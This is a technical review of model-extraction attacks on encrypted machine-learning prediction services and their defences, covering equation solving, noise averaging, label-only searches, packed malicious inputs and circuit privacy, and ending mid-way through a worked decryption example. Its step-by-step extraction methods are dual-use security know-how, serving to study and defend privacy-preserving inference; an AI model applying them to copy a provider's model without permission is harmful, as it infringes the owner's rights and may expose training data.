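*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gave the first systematic demonstration of model extraction on commercial services. These services worked on unencrypted inputs and returned both probabilities and labels. In local tests, the researchers trained two-class logistic models on six data sets with d = 2 to 112 features, sent each model d + 1 random inputs and solved the resulting equations. The copies gave the same label as the originals on every input tested, and their probabilities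 differed by less than a billionth on average. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices.

The attackers then copied models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's service. Copying a model that recognises handwritten digits, with 64 features and ten classes, took 650 queries, 70 seconds and $0.07. Copying a model that predicts people's income took 1,485 queries and $0.15. The income model needed more queries because Amazon sorted numerical features into ranges before applying the model, and the attackers first had to find the boundaries of these ranges. Both copies agreed with the originals on all tested inputs.

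The number of queries needed to copy the model depends on how many weights it has, not on how much data the owner collected to fit them. As Tramèr and colleagues point out, anyone who wants more than d + 1 predictions from a two-class model with d features can save money by copying it. A clinic that charges for each prediction from a 30-feature model could earn only 31 fees from such a customer.

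### What encryption changes

The same kind of attack works on encrypted services. In *Efficiently Stealing your Machine Learning Models*, Reith, Schneider and Tkachenko (2019) attacked a homomorphically encrypted protocol for locating a user inside a building. Its model was a support vector regression, another method for predicting numbers. They extracted a highly accurate copy with 854 queries, and estimated that the attack would cost $0.09 at Amazon's prices and take seven minutes over the internet.

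Encryption, however, stops the server from checking queries for signs of an attack. An unencrypted service can look for long series of nearly identical inputs, or for inputs that no real patient would have. Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues note in *Model Stealing Attacks On FHE-based Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning through Adversarial Examples* that most existing defences rely on detecting such suspicious inputs. They copied an encrypted image classifier with 5,000 queries, a tenth the size of its training set, and the copy was only 7% less accurate.

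Being unable to inspect queries matters less to the server when the regression model is small. An attacker needs so few queries that she can use ordinary ones, and a clinic that could read the three pairs of grades above would see nothing odd about them. Inspection would be more useful against attacks that need hundreds or thousands of queries, such as attacks on services that add noise or return only labels.

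### Limiting the number of queries

Even one exact score leaks something about the model, so no bound on the number of queries can justify Mandal and Gong's assumption that a bounded number leaks nothing. A limit of d queries does prevent the user from solving for every weight, because infinitely many models then fit all her answers. But she may still learn enough to predict some scores. After the first two queries in the table, she knows that θ1 = 1 and θ0 + 2θ2 = -3, so she can predict the score of every patient whose second grade is 2, which covers five of the 25 possible pairs of grades.

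Such a limit would also restrict honest users. With 30 features, a patient who checks her risk every month would use up her 30 queries in two and a half years. A daily limit would only delay an attacker, who would recover the whole model in 31 days at one query a day.

Several users can also pool their answers, or one user can pretend to be several. In PINFER, a user can create a new key for each request, so the server would have to tie any limit on requests to something harder to replace, such as a paid account or a verified identity. That would make it harder for honest users to stay anonymous.

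### Rounding the answer

Rounding the probabilities, as Joye and Petitcolas suggest, would require another protocol and help little. If the clinic rounds to two decimals, the user in the example gets 0.27, 0.50 and 0.95. Inverting the sigmoid gives the scores -0.995, 0 and 2.944, and solving the equations gives the weights (-6.92, 0.99, 1.97). If she guesses that the true weights are whole numbers, she can round these to get the exact model.

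Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on logistic models with several classes. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three decimals made the copies less accurate, but they were still much better than copies made from the same number of labels.

### Adding noise

The server can add noise to a hidden score, but the user can remove most of it by repeating the same query and averaging the replies. If the noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s, the average of k replies has an error of about s/√k.

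Suppose the clinic adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score. The user submits the grades (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) 100 times each and averages the replies for each pair, which reduces the error in each score to about 1/√100 = 0.1. She uses the first average as her estimate of θ0. To estimate θ1, she subtracts the first average from the second and divides by 4, which leaves an error of about 0.04. She estimates θ2 in the same way from the third average. After these 300 queries, she can round her estimates to the exact weights.

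Honest patients, who ask only once, get the full noise. A patient with a score of -1 should see a probability of 27%. With this noise, she sees a figure between 12% and 50% about two thirds of the time, and a figure above 50%, which means "high risk", 16% of the time. The clinic can make the attack more expensive with stronger noise, but the number of queries grows only with the square of s, and the predictions soon become useless:

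| Standard deviation of the noise | Queries needed to reduce the error to 0.1 | Wrong label for a patient with a score of -1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 | 2% |
| 1 | 300 | 16% |
| 2 | 1,200 | 31% |
| 10 | 30,000 | 46% |

An encrypted service cannot store its noisy replies and reuse them for repeated queries, as an unencrypted service could, because it cannot tell that two requests contain the same grades. It could instead add noise to its weights once and use the same noisy weights for every query. Repeated queries would then give identical answers, but the user could extract the noisy model with d + 1 queries and make the same predictions as the service.

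### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a formal guarantee about what random noise hides. A randomised procedure M has this property if, for any two neighbouring inputs D and D' and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D') in S] + δ,

where ε and δ are small numbers that set the strength of the guarantee. What it protects depends on which inputs count as neighbouring.

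Usually, D and D' are two training sets that differ in one person's record, and M is the training algorithm. The finished weights then reveal little about any one patient. This remains true however many queries users send, because the predictions depend on the training data only through the weights. But the guarantee does not keep the weights secret. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. It is perfectly private for the patients, yet anyone can recover its weights by solving equations.

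To protect the weights, D and D' would have to be two slightly different models, and M would be the server's noisy answer. Tramèr and colleagues suggested this but left open how it would work and how much noise it would need. The guarantee weakens with every answer, because the values of ε can add up. If ε is 0.1 for one answer, the factor e^ε is about 1.11, but after 50 answers it can reach e^5, about 148. The server would eventually have to add more noise or stop answering, so it would need a query limit in addition to the noise.

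A query limit restricts only the number of answers, so 30 exact scores still give the user 30 exact equations. Differential privacy restricts how much the answers reveal, whatever the user does with them or already knows. However, it only prevents her from telling similar models apart, so she may still learn the approximate weights.

### Returning only labels

If the service returns only labels, through a private comparison, the user no longer gets an equation from each answer. She can still find inputs on the boundary between the two classes, where the score is zero. Suppose the clinic accepts fractional grades. With a second grade of 2, the label is "low risk" for a first grade of 2 and "high risk" for a first grade of 4. The user tries 3, then 2.5, then 2.75, and keeps halving the interval in which the label changes. After 20 queries she has located the boundary, at 3, to within about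 two millionths. This gives her the equation

θ0 + 3θ1 + 2θ2 = 0.

A second boundary point, with grades 1 and 3, gives θ0 + θ1 + 3θ2 = 0. The two equations imply θ2 = 2θ1 and θ0 = -7θ1, so the weights are (-7, 1, 2) times an unknown positive number. The user cannot learn this number from labels, because doubling all the weights does not change the sign of any score. The user therefore gets a model that predicts every label but not the probabilities.

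Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek described an attack of this kind in 2005. When Tramèr and colleagues ran it on their two-class logistic models, it needed about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, 50 times as many as solving equations. They also tried a method that needs fewer queries. It fits a copy to the labels received so far, queries the inputs where the copy's predictions are least certain, and fits it again. With 827 queries on average, the copies gave the same labels as the originals on more than 99% of tested inputs.

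In PINFER's label protocol, 2,050 predictions would take about 230 MB of messages, which would not deter a determined attacker. But a query limit is much more practical when the server returns labels instead of exact scores. A limit of 100 queries does not protect a model with 30 features if it returns exact scores. With labels, copying models with an average of 41 weights took 827 queries, or about 20 per weight, which suggests roughly 600 queries for a model with 30 features. A user limited to 100 labels would probably get a much rougher copy.

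### Shuffled answers

Some designers of encrypted neural networks have tried to hide the weights by shuffling the answers. A linear layer works like m regression models that share d inputs and return m scores. *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Biswas, Chartier and colleagues, 2025) describes SAFHIRE, a system in which the server computes each layer on encrypted inputs and returns the scores in a secret order. The user decrypts them, applies a simple nonlinear function and sends the encrypted results back for the next layer. The encryption also adds a little noise to the scores. Biswas and colleagues argue that the shuffling and noise together provide differential privacy and make it "practically impossible to reconstruct the model", even for a user who sends arbitrary inputs.

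Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, refuted this with an attack that takes d + 1 queries per layer:

1. The user submits only zeros and receives the m constant terms in an unknown order.
2. For each feature, she submits a 1 for that feature and zeros for the rest. She receives m sums, each consisting of a constant term and that feature's weight.
3. She rounds every number to the nearest value that the layer can produce. Decryption is reliable only if the noise is smaller than half the gap between neighbouring values, so rounding removes the noise completely.
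4. She sorts each list.

The user learns the layer's sorted constants and, for each feature, the sorted sums of constant and weight, but not which numbers belong to the same output. Suppose the clinic adds a diabetes model with the weights (-4, 3, 1) and returns both scores in a secret order. Grades of (0, 0) give -7 and -4, and grades of (1, 0) give -6 and -1. The user cannot tell whether the output with the constant -7 rose to -6 or to -1, so its first weight could be 1 or 6. Grades of (0, 1) give -5 and -3, so its second weight could be 2 or 4.

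In this small example, a further query with the grades (1, 1) returns -4 and 0, and only one of the four remaining combinations produces these scores. For real networks, *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li et al., 2026) presents a way to line up differently shuffled replies. This attack recovered close approximations of the weights of two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, for about $1 in queries.

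Kim and Lee tested their attack on ResNet-20, an image-recognition network with about 270,000 weights. With 5,712 queries, they recovered the summaries of all 21 linear layers without error. Shuffling the outputs differently for each query did not help the server.

They also found two mistakes in the argument from differential privacy. First, the guarantee compares two inputs to the same model, so it doesn't limit how well a user can tell two models apart. Second, the guarantee is meaningless even for two inputs to the same model. The noise is smaller than half the gap between two different scores, so they can never produce the same noisy reply, and the inequality then holds only if δ is at least 1.

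Stronger noise did not fix the scheme. With noise 100 times the limit for reliable decryption, Kim and Lee could still identify which of 20 separately trained networks they were querying. At 1,000 times the limit they no longer could, but the network's accuracy fell from 82% to 59%. Even then, averaging five replies to each query cut the mean error in the recovered values from 0.92 to 0.38.

A single regression model has only one output, so each sorted list contains one number and there is nothing to shuffle. The summary reveals the whole model, since the all-zero query returns θ0 and the other queries return θ0 + θ1, θ0 + θ2 and so on. The attack then amounts to solving equations, and it adds no new threat to PrivFL or PINFER. The finding about noise still applies to regression services that use lattice-based encryption, because the small errors this encryption introduces do not protect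 the weights. A service with several classes could shuffle its scores, but then the user would not know which disease each score referred to. SAFHIRE leaves its last layer unshuffled for the same reason.

### What the weights reveal about the training data

Recovered weights can also expose the people whose data the server used for training. Tramèr and colleagues used about 41,000 queries to copy a face-recognition model, a logistic model with 40 classes and 412,160 weights. Each class was one person, and they reconstructed all 40 faces by searching for the image that the copy matched most strongly to each person. An earlier attack, which queried the original model directly, would have needed about 800,000 queries.

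A typical medical regression reveals much less, because each class contains many patients and a few dozen weights cannot store their records. The weights mainly show how strongly each test result is associated with the disease. The risk is greater for models that contain training examples, such as kernel logistic regression, which compares each new input with stored records. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a model of this kind and recovered recognisable images of handwritten digits from its training set.

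## What more can a user learn by breaking the rules?

A user who breaks the rules can learn a whole linear model from a single query, whereas one who sends only permitted inputs needs d + 1 queries. She does this by encrypting numbers so large that the weights appear side by side in the score. The server does not detect this because it cannot read her features or its own reply.

Laur and Lipmaa (2007), in *A New Protocol for Conditional Disclosure of Secrets and Its Applications*, explain that many protocols that compute on a user's ciphertexts are private only if her inputs come from a limited range. A user who carefully chooses an input outside that range can learn some or all of the server's secret. Their examples include the private scalar product protocol by Goethals and colleagues, which uses the same calculation as a linear prediction.

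### Packing the weights into one score

Suppose the clinic's weights are θ = (3, -2, 5) and grades may run from 0 to 4. A user encrypts 100 and 10,000 instead of two grades. Her score is

t = 3 - 2 × 100 + 5 × 10,000 = 49,803.

If she knows that every weight is a whole number between -49 and 49, she can read the weights off two digits at a time:

1. The last two digits are 03, so θ0 = 3.
2. Subtracting 3 and dividing by 100 leaves 498. Its last two digits are 98, which is too large for a weight, so they stand for -2.
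3. Adding 2 and dividing by 100 leaves 5, which is θ2.

This works for any linear model, as long as the gaps between the chosen inputs are wider than the range of the weights and the score still fits in the message space. If the user underestimates the range, neighbouring weights overlap in the score. She can detect this by checking her copy of the model against an ordinary prediction, and try again with wider gaps.

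Adding noise to the score does not stop the attack. If the clinic adds 12, the user decrypts 49,815. She mistakes θ0 for 15 but still recovers the coefficients -2 and 5 correctly. This much noise would also ruin ordinary predictions, because the clinic's real scores only range from -5 to 23.

### What fits into the published parameters

The security proofs by Joye and Petitcolas and by Mandal and Gong cover only semi-honest users, so this attack does not contradict those proofs. The figures below are calculated from the protocols' published parameters, assuming all weights lie between -1 and 1.

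In the PINFER example, the model has 30 features and 53-bit precision. With room for the sign and a small safety margin, each weight takes up 55 bits. The constant term has the larger scale of 2^106 and takes up 108 bits. The user therefore encrypts

xj = 2^(108 + 55(j - 1)) for j = 1, ..., 30,

and the whole model fits into 108 + 30 × 55 = 1,758 bits. The message space has 2,048 bits, so one query is enough, and it would be enough for up to 35 features.

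PrivFL's 256-bit message space holds less. At a precision of 36 bits, the highest PrivFL allows for logistic predictions, a linear prediction can hold the constant term and four weights. Once the user knows the constant term, she can subtract it and read six weights from each further reply. She would need four queries instead of 23 to learn a model with 22 features, like the largest one that Mandal and Gong trained for linear regression.

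| Message space | Precision | Queries with permitted inputs, 30 features | Queries with packed inputs, 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 bits (PINFER) | 53 bits | 31 | 1 |
| 256 bits (PrivFL) | 36 bits | 31 | 6 |
| 112 bits (just enough for honest scores) | 53 bits | 31 | 16 |

Packing matters most when the server limits queries or charges for them, because even a strict limit is useless if one packed query reveals everything.

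### When the server decrypts

The same attack works in PINFER's dual version, where the user computes on the server's encrypted weights and the server decrypts the result. She computes E(θ0) × E(θ1)^100 × E(θ2)^10000, adds her mask, and removes it from the server's answer to get 49,803. The server sees only a random number because of the mask.

The server in effect decrypts any ciphertext a user sends, so it must not use this key for anything else. In PrivFL's training phase, for example, the server sends its current weights to the phones encrypted under its own key. If it also used that key for dual predictions, a user could get the server to decrypt the weights from every round of training.

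PINFER's label protocol also lets the user compute the masked score herself, and she can subtract a number c of her choice before sending it. She then learns whether t ≥ c instead of whether t ≥ 0. In the clinic's first model, with weights (-7, 1, 2), a patient with grades 2 and 3 has a score of 1. She finds it by halving the remaining range each time:

| Number subtracted | Label returned | What she concludes |
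|---|---|---|
| 0 | high risk | the score is at least 0 |
| 3 | low risk | it is 0, 1 or 2 |
| 1 | high risk | it is 1 or 2 |
| 2 | low risk | it is 1 |

With 53-bit precision, she needs up to 112 queries to find a score exactly. She can also find a single weight in about 55 queries by leaving out the other ciphertexts. With permitted inputs, she can learn the weights from labels only up to an unknown positive factor. This attack gives her that factor, so she can also copy the model's probabilities.

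### Inconsistent answers in PrivFL's second round

In PrivFL's logistic protocol, the user decrypts a masked score z = t + r and should return encryptions of z² and σ3(z). A malicious user can return two other numbers, b and a. The server's formula then gives

σ3(t) + (a - σ3(z)) - 3q3r(b - z²).

The server's mask r equals z - t, and the user knows z, so the result depends only on the score t and on numbers she already has. In the earlier example, with σ3(x) = 1 + 2x + x³, t = 2, r = 3 and z = 5, she decrypts 4 instead of 13 if she returns 26 instead of 25 for z². Substituting r = 5 - t gives t³ + 5t - 14 = 4, so t = 2. Lying gives her a different equation for the score but no information beyond the score, which she can usually work out from the honest answer.

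Packed inputs are a bigger problem for this protocol. The user receives the cubic's value at the packed score, reduced modulo the size of the message space. She holds the secret key, so she knows how this modulus factors and can solve the cubic. In PrivFL the modulus is a power of two, so she can find the possible scores one bit at a time. Usually there are only a few, which she can test with another query.

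### Leaving less room in the reply

A smaller message space limits how many weights fit into a reply. The Joye-Libert scheme lets the parties choose the size of the message space separately from the size of the modulus. For linear predictions, the 112 bits in the table above would be enough. PrivFL's logistic protocol needs a larger message space, and a user could pack more weights into the extra room.

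Paillier's message space is as large as its modulus, so it cannot shrink without weakening the encryption. The server can get the same effect with an encoding that Laur and Lipmaa use for a different purpose. It picks a number K slightly larger than the range of honest scores and returns an encryption of

t + Kρ,

where ρ is a random whole number between 0 and about N/K. The user divides the decrypted number by K and keeps the remainder.

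With K = 100, a patient with grades 2 and 3 decrypts 14 plus a random multiple of 100, and still gets her score of 14. The packed query gives 49,803 plus a random multiple of 100, from which the user learns only that θ0 = 3. Whatever the user encrypts, each reply reveals at most about log2(K) bits about the weights. The server only has to encrypt θ0 + Kρ instead of θ0, so the defence adds almost no overhead.

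It does not remove the user's advantage completely. Honest scores have twice as many bits as a single weight, so she can still fit two weights into a reply and copy the 30-feature model with 16 queries.

Exponential ElGamal, which Laur and Lipmaa call lifted ElGamal, makes large results hard to decrypt. It encrypts m as

(g^r, g^m × h^r),

where g and h = g^s are public, s is the secret key and r is random. Decryption yields g^m, and the user has to search for m. Standard methods take about as many steps as the square root of the number of possible values. At 16-bit precision, an honest score has about 2^38 possible values, so the search takes about half a million steps. At 53-bit precision it would take about 2^56 steps, which is far too slow for a prediction service.

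A determined attacker can search for longer than an honest user. At 16-bit precision, four packed weights have about 2^72 possible values, and she could find them in roughly 100 billion steps. She can also test a guess about the whole model with one packed query, by computing g^m for the guessed weights and comparing it with the decrypted reply. Exponential ElGamal therefore suits low-precision models, but it does not limit the information in a reply as strictly as the random multiples of K do.

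### Proving that inputs are in range

The server can instead require a zero-knowledge proof that every encrypted feature lies in its permitted range. For example, the user can encrypt each bit of a feature separately and prove that each ciphertext contains 0 or 1. The server then combines the encrypted bits by addition, so no feature can exceed its agreed bit length.

With Paillier encryption, 30 features of 54 bits each would require 1,620 ciphertexts, or about 830 kB before adding the proofs. An ordinary request takes 15 kB. Real measurements rarely need such precision. If each feature is a whole number from 0 to 255, the request shrinks to 240 ciphertexts, or about 123 kB.

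Laur and Lipmaa point out that an interactive proof also adds messages, because the server has to send the user a random challenge. A non-interactive proof avoids this, but it needs either public random data that both sides trust or a hash function that the security proof treats as perfectly random.

### Conditional disclosure of secrets

Laur and Lipmaa propose that the server lock its answer so that only a user with permitted inputs can open it. This requires no range proofs or extra messages.

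The basic step tests for a single value. Suppose the server holds E(α), an encryption of the user's grade, and wants to release a secret β only if α = x. It picks a random number r and returns an encryption of

r(α - x) + β,

which it can compute with additions and known constants. If α = x, the user decrypts β. Otherwise she should see only a random number.

For a prediction, the server combines many such tests:

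1. The user sends her encrypted features as usual.
2. The server picks a random number T and returns an encryption of t + T.
3. It splits T into random shares, one for each feature, that add up to T. For each feature and each permitted grade, it returns a test that releases that feature's share if the grade matches.
4. The user decrypts the tests that match her grades, adds the shares and subtracts T from t + T.

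A user who sends 100 and 10,000 matches no test, so she never learns T, and t + T is useless to her.

The basic test is not safe with Paillier encryption, because the user knows the two primes whose product is the modulus. Suppose N = 35 and the server tests for grade 2 with the secret β = 9. The user sends an encryption of 7, which is 2 + 5. The result is 5r + 9, which always has remainder 4 modulo 5, so she learns the secret's remainder modulo 5 without having a permitted grade. Laur and Lipmaa prevent this by adding a random multiple of 2^ℓ to an ℓ-bit secret before encrypting it. By their formula, a test with a 2,048-bit modulus can then release up to 945 bits with a leakage of at most 2^(-80). This is more than enough for a 112-bit score, because the server only has to release the last part of T and one extra bit.

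With 30 features and five permitted grades for each, the server sends 150 tests and the masked score. The reply grows from half a kilobyte to about 77 kB, and the request stays the same size. With 54-bit features, the user would have to encrypt every bit separately, and the server would send two tests per bit, about 1.7 MB in total.

The guarantee holds against malicious users but assumes a semi-honest server. Laur and Lipmaa consider this assumption realistic because there are few service providers, auditors can check them, and they have a reputation to lose. They also note that no two-message protocol can be fully secure against malicious parties on both sides.

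Conditional disclosure does not prevent model extraction with permitted inputs, so it is worthwhile only if the server also enforces a strict query limit.

### What the ciphertext reveals about the calculation

Even a user who sends only permitted inputs may learn about the weights from the form of the server's reply, unless the reply has circuit privacy. Döttling and Dujmovic (2022), in *Maliciously Circuit-Private FHE from Information-Theoretic Principles*, distinguish semi-honest circuit privacy, which covers only correctly generated keys and ciphertexts, from malicious circuit privacy, which covers any keys and ciphertexts.

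A Paillier reply is secure against a semi-honest user if the server multiplies it by a fresh encryption. But in the original protocol the user makes the key, and she can choose a faulty one, such as the modulus 5 × 11 that a cheating server could use in the dual version. If she then sends the number 2 in place of an encrypted feature, the reply modulo 11 reveals that feature's weight modulo 5. To prevent this, the server can demand a zero-knowledge proof that the key is valid, which the user has to give only once.

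Lattice-based schemes can leak the weights even to a user who follows every rule. Their ciphertexts contain a small amount of random noise, which decryption removes. When the server multiplies a ciphertext by a weight, it multiplies the noise too. The user knows the noise in the ciphertexts she sent, and she can use her secret key to compute the noise in the reply.

In many of these schemes, the noise consists of thousands of numbers per ciphertext. Suppose there are just two, and the patient's encrypted grades contain the noise (3, 1) and (-2, 4). The clinic uses the weights (-7, 1, 2). The noise in its reply is

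1 × (3, 1) + 2 × (-2, 4) = (-1, 9).

The patient therefore has two equations, 3θ1 - 2θ2 = -1 and θ1 + 4θ2 = 9, which give θ1 = 1 and θ2 = 2. Her grades are 2 and 3 and her score is 1, so θ0 = -7, and she has learned the whole model from one honest query. With thousands of noise values, the same method would work for thousands of features.

The server can prevent this by noise flooding, adding new noise so large that the old noise no longer makes a noticeable difference. To reduce the leak to about one in 2^40, the new noise must be about 2^40 times as large as the old. The ciphertexts then need larger numbers to keep the message readable, which weakens the encryption unless the parties also increase its other parameters. Döttling and Dujmovic say that this method, which goes back to Craig Gentry, typically leads to poor parameters, and that later methods achieve semi-honest circuit privacy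 with very little overhead.

Circuit privacy is harder to achieve against a malicious user, who may send malformed ciphertexts. Rafail Ostrovsky and two colleagues first achieved this for fully homomorphic encryption in 2014, using conditional disclosure to make the reply independent of the server's calculation if a ciphertext is malformed. Döttling and Dujmovic instead have the server hide its possible answers with two random strings. They compress an intermediate ciphertext until it is too short to hold both strings, so the user must lose information about at least one. Decompressing the ciphertext takes a lot of computation.

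Neither version stops packed inputs, because an encryption of 10,000 is a valid ciphertext and 49,803 is the correct result for it. A service that uses lattice-based encryption therefore needs a range check or a small message space as well as circuit privacy.

### Attacks and defences for neural networks

A malicious user can do more damage to a neural network if it exchanges data with her between layers. *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) attacks hybrid protocols, which use homomorphic encryption for the linear layers and other cryptographic methods for the nonlinear ones. Between layers, the user and the server each hold a share of every intermediate value. The user can add any number to her share without the server detecting it.

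The attack works even if the service returns only labels. The user first finds an input on the boundary between two classes, where almost any change inside the network affects the label. She then targets a value y that enters a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose y = 5. If she subtracts 3 before the ReLU and adds 3 afterwards, the result is still 5. If she uses 6 instead, the result becomes 6 and the label may change. She learns y by finding the amount at which the label starts to change. She can also set all but one of a layer's inputs to zero and read off the weights one at a time.

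On ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with 11.7 million parameters, Chen and Fan needed an average of 45.8 queries per parameter, and the average relative error was below 0.01%. At that rate, copying the whole network would take over 500 million queries, so the attack is more practical for small networks or selected layers.

A regression that returns a score after one request and one reply has no intermediate values to shift. PrivFL's logistic protocol has one such value, but shifting it reveals only the score. The closest equivalent is PINFER's label protocol, where the user can shift the score before the comparison. Chen and Fan recommend protocols designed for malicious users, or methods with a fixed number of rounds that never hand over intermediate values. A single round is not enough for PINFER because the user computes the masked score herself, so she would have to prove that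 she computed it correctly.

Zhang, Zheng and Bao (2025), in *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model*, try to protect the weights of a linear layer even from users who choose their inputs freely. Their Private Linear Layer returns

y = xA + sA + E mod q,

where A contains the weights, s is a secret shift, E is random noise and q is a fixed number. They argue that recovering A is as hard as a variant of learning with errors, the problem behind most lattice-based encryption.

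The argument assumes random inputs, but a user can choose hers. The shift s stays the same from query to query, so subtracting one answer from another cancels it. Suppose q = 10 and a model with one output returns 6.4 for the input (0, 0) and 7.2 for (1, 0). The difference of 0.8 is the first weight plus noise, and the user can average repeated queries to find that the weight is 1. If a weight is too large for q, she can submit a number smaller than 1.

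The design also depends on retraining the network to work despite the shift, the noise and the wrapping. Zhang and colleagues say that suitable settings may not exist for every task. A linear regression has no later layers to correct the distorted score, and if the server told the user how to correct it, she could recover the ordinary score. The Private Linear Layer is therefore of little use for regression.

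*RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) considers a user who wants to fool a model instead of copying it, for example to get past a face-recognition system. She sends a slightly changed image and keeps the change if the score for the correct class falls. All her messages are valid, so range checks would not help. RobPI adds random noise to the scores so that she often keeps the wrong changes. In tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, it stopped 91.9% of attempts to force a particular false label, with about 300 queries per image.

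When the attacker sent each image three times and averaged the scores, the rate fell to 83.5%. Xue and colleagues then used noise with an average of 3 instead of zero, which raised the rate again to about 90%. Neither kind of noise would protect the weights of a regression model. Noise with an average of 3 would make the user's estimate of θ0 too high by 3, but she could still recover all the other weights from the differences between averaged scores. Honest patients would receive scores that are too high by 3 on average.

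## What does an encrypted prediction cost?

For a linear model with 30 features, the user and the server exchange 12 to 16 kB. In PrivFL's tests with similar models, a linear prediction took less than half a second of computing, almost all of it on the user's side. Most of that time went into a single decryption, which a better algorithm could make about 30 times faster.

### Operations and messages

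Mandal and Gong count the operations in PrivFL's two prediction protocols. For a model with d features, they are:

| | Linear | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| Encryptions by the user | d | d + 2 |
| Decryptions by the user | 1 | 2 |
| Multiplications of two ciphertexts by the server | d | d + 3 |
| Powers of a ciphertext computed by the server | d | d + 2 |
| Encryptions by the server | 1 | 3 |
| Ciphertexts exchanged | d + 1 | d + 4 |
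| Round trips | 1 | 2 |

The steps of the logistic protocol add up to d + 4 ciphertext multiplications, one more than the stated count, but the difference doesn't matter in practice. In PINFER's original version, the linear column applies to both kinds of regression, because the user computes the sigmoid herself.

Multiplying two ciphertexts takes one modular multiplication. Raising a ciphertext to a power takes about one and a half multiplications per bit of the exponent, so using a 53-bit weight as the exponent takes about 80. A Paillier encryption raises a random number to the power N, which takes about 3,070 multiplications if N has 2,048 bits. That is as much computation as raising ciphertexts to almost 40 such weights.

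Negative weights can remove this advantage. If a programmer encodes -3 as N - 3 and uses that as the exponent, computing the power takes as long as an encryption. The server should instead invert the ciphertext and raise the result to the power 3.

The amount of data depends only on the number of ciphertexts and their length. A Joye-Libert ciphertext is as long as the modulus, and a Paillier ciphertext is twice as long.

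| | Joye-Libert, 3,072-bit modulus | Paillier, 2,048-bit modulus | Paillier, 3,072-bit modulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ciphertext | 384 bytes | 512 bytes | 768 bytes |
| Linear, 30 features | 11.9 kB | 15.9 kB | 23.8 kB |
| Logistic, 30 features | 13.1 kB | 17.4 kB | 26.1 kB |
| Linear, 1,000 features | 384 kB | 513 kB | 769 kB |
| Logistic, 1,000 features | 386 kB | 514 kB | 771 kB |

The middle column uses PINFER's key length, which is less secure than the other two. For 30 features, Joye and Petitcolas estimate about 15 kB for the request and under 1 kB for the reply. This agrees with the table, since 30 ciphertexts and the public key take 15.6 kB and the reply is one ciphertext. Returning only a label takes about 112 kB.

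### Network delay

Suppose the user's connection carries 10 megabits per second and a round trip takes 50 milliseconds. With Joye-Libert ciphertexts, the network adds the following delay:

| | Waiting for round trips | Transferring data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 30 features | 50 ms | 10 ms | 60 ms |
| Logistic, 30 features | 100 ms | 10 ms | 110 ms |
| Linear, 1,000 features | 50 ms | 308 ms | 358 ms |
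| Logistic, 1,000 features | 100 ms | 308 ms | 408 ms |

PrivFL's extra round trip nearly doubles the delay for a small model but barely changes it for a large one. PINFER's logistic predictions need only one round trip, so their delays are the same as those in the linear rows.

### PrivFL's timings

Mandal and Gong wrote PrivFL in C and timed it on a desktop with a 3.4 GHz Intel i7, using a single CPU and excluding network time. They tested six linear models with 8 to 22 features and five logistic models with 9 to 32 features.

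| | User | Server |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 422 to 447 ms | 3 to 8 ms |
| Logistic | 884 to 951 ms | 6.5 to 37 ms |

The user's time hardly depends on the number of features, because most of it is spent on decryption. In separate tests, one encryption took 0.8 ms and one decryption about 403 ms. At those speeds, the 22-feature model should take the user 18 ms to encrypt and 403 ms to decrypt, or 421 ms in total, which is close to the measured 447 ms. A logistic prediction takes the user twice as long because she decrypts twice. The server never decrypts anything, so it finishes in a few milliseconds.

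On the connection described above, a 30-feature linear prediction would take about half a second in total and a logistic one just under a second. The second decryption accounts for about 400 ms of the difference, and the second round trip for only 50 ms.

With 1,000 features, encryption would matter more. The user would spend 0.8 seconds encrypting, at 0.8 ms per feature, and 0.4 seconds decrypting. The server's linear timings are roughly 0.3 to 0.5 ms per feature, so it would need up to half a second.

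Two of the published figures look odd. The first is from the separate tests, where raising a ciphertext to a power took about 6 ms. At that speed, 22 features would take the server more than 130 ms, but the measured time was 8 ms. The tests probably used exponents as long as the modulus, since raising a ciphertext to such an exponent would take about seven times as long as an encryption. The second is the longest server time, 37 ms, which was for a logistic model with 20 features, while the model with 32 features took only 11 ms.

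Mandal and Gong designed PrivFL for phones but left tests on smartphones for later. A slower processor would lengthen the decryption in particular.

### Why decryption is slow

The Joye-Libert scheme extends the 1982 encryption scheme of Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, which encrypts one bit per ciphertext. *LightPHE* (2024), a paper on a Python library for homomorphic encryption, shows that multiplying two Goldwasser-Micali ciphertexts gives an encryption of the exclusive or of their bits. One plus one therefore gives zero, so the older scheme cannot add up a score.

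Benhamouda, Herranz and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Cryptosystems From 2^k-th Power Residue Symbols*, describe the extended scheme, which encrypts a k-bit number m as

c = y^m × x^(2^k) mod N.

Here x is random, y is part of the public key, and N = pq is the product of two primes chosen so that 2^k divides p - 1. Multiplying two ciphertexts adds their messages modulo 2^k.

To decrypt, the user raises c to the power (p - 1)/2^k modulo p. This turns the random factor into x^(p-1), which is 1 modulo p, and leaves α^m, where α = y^((p-1)/2^k). She knows α but cannot feasibly try all 2^256 possible values of m, so she recovers m one bit at a time, starting with the lowest. Raising α^m to the power 2^(k-1) gives 1 if m is even and -1 if m is odd. She then divides out that bit's contribution and finds the next bit.

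Suppose p = 17, q = 7, k = 3 and y = 3. The server returns a score of 3, encrypted with x = 2 as 3³ × 2⁸ mod 119 = 10. The user computes 10² mod 17 = 15. She also knows that α = 3² = 9, and that dividing by 9 modulo 17 is the same as multiplying by 2.

| Bit | Test modulo 17 | Value of the bit | Number left after dividing it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 15⁴ = -1 | 1 | 15 × 2 = 13 |
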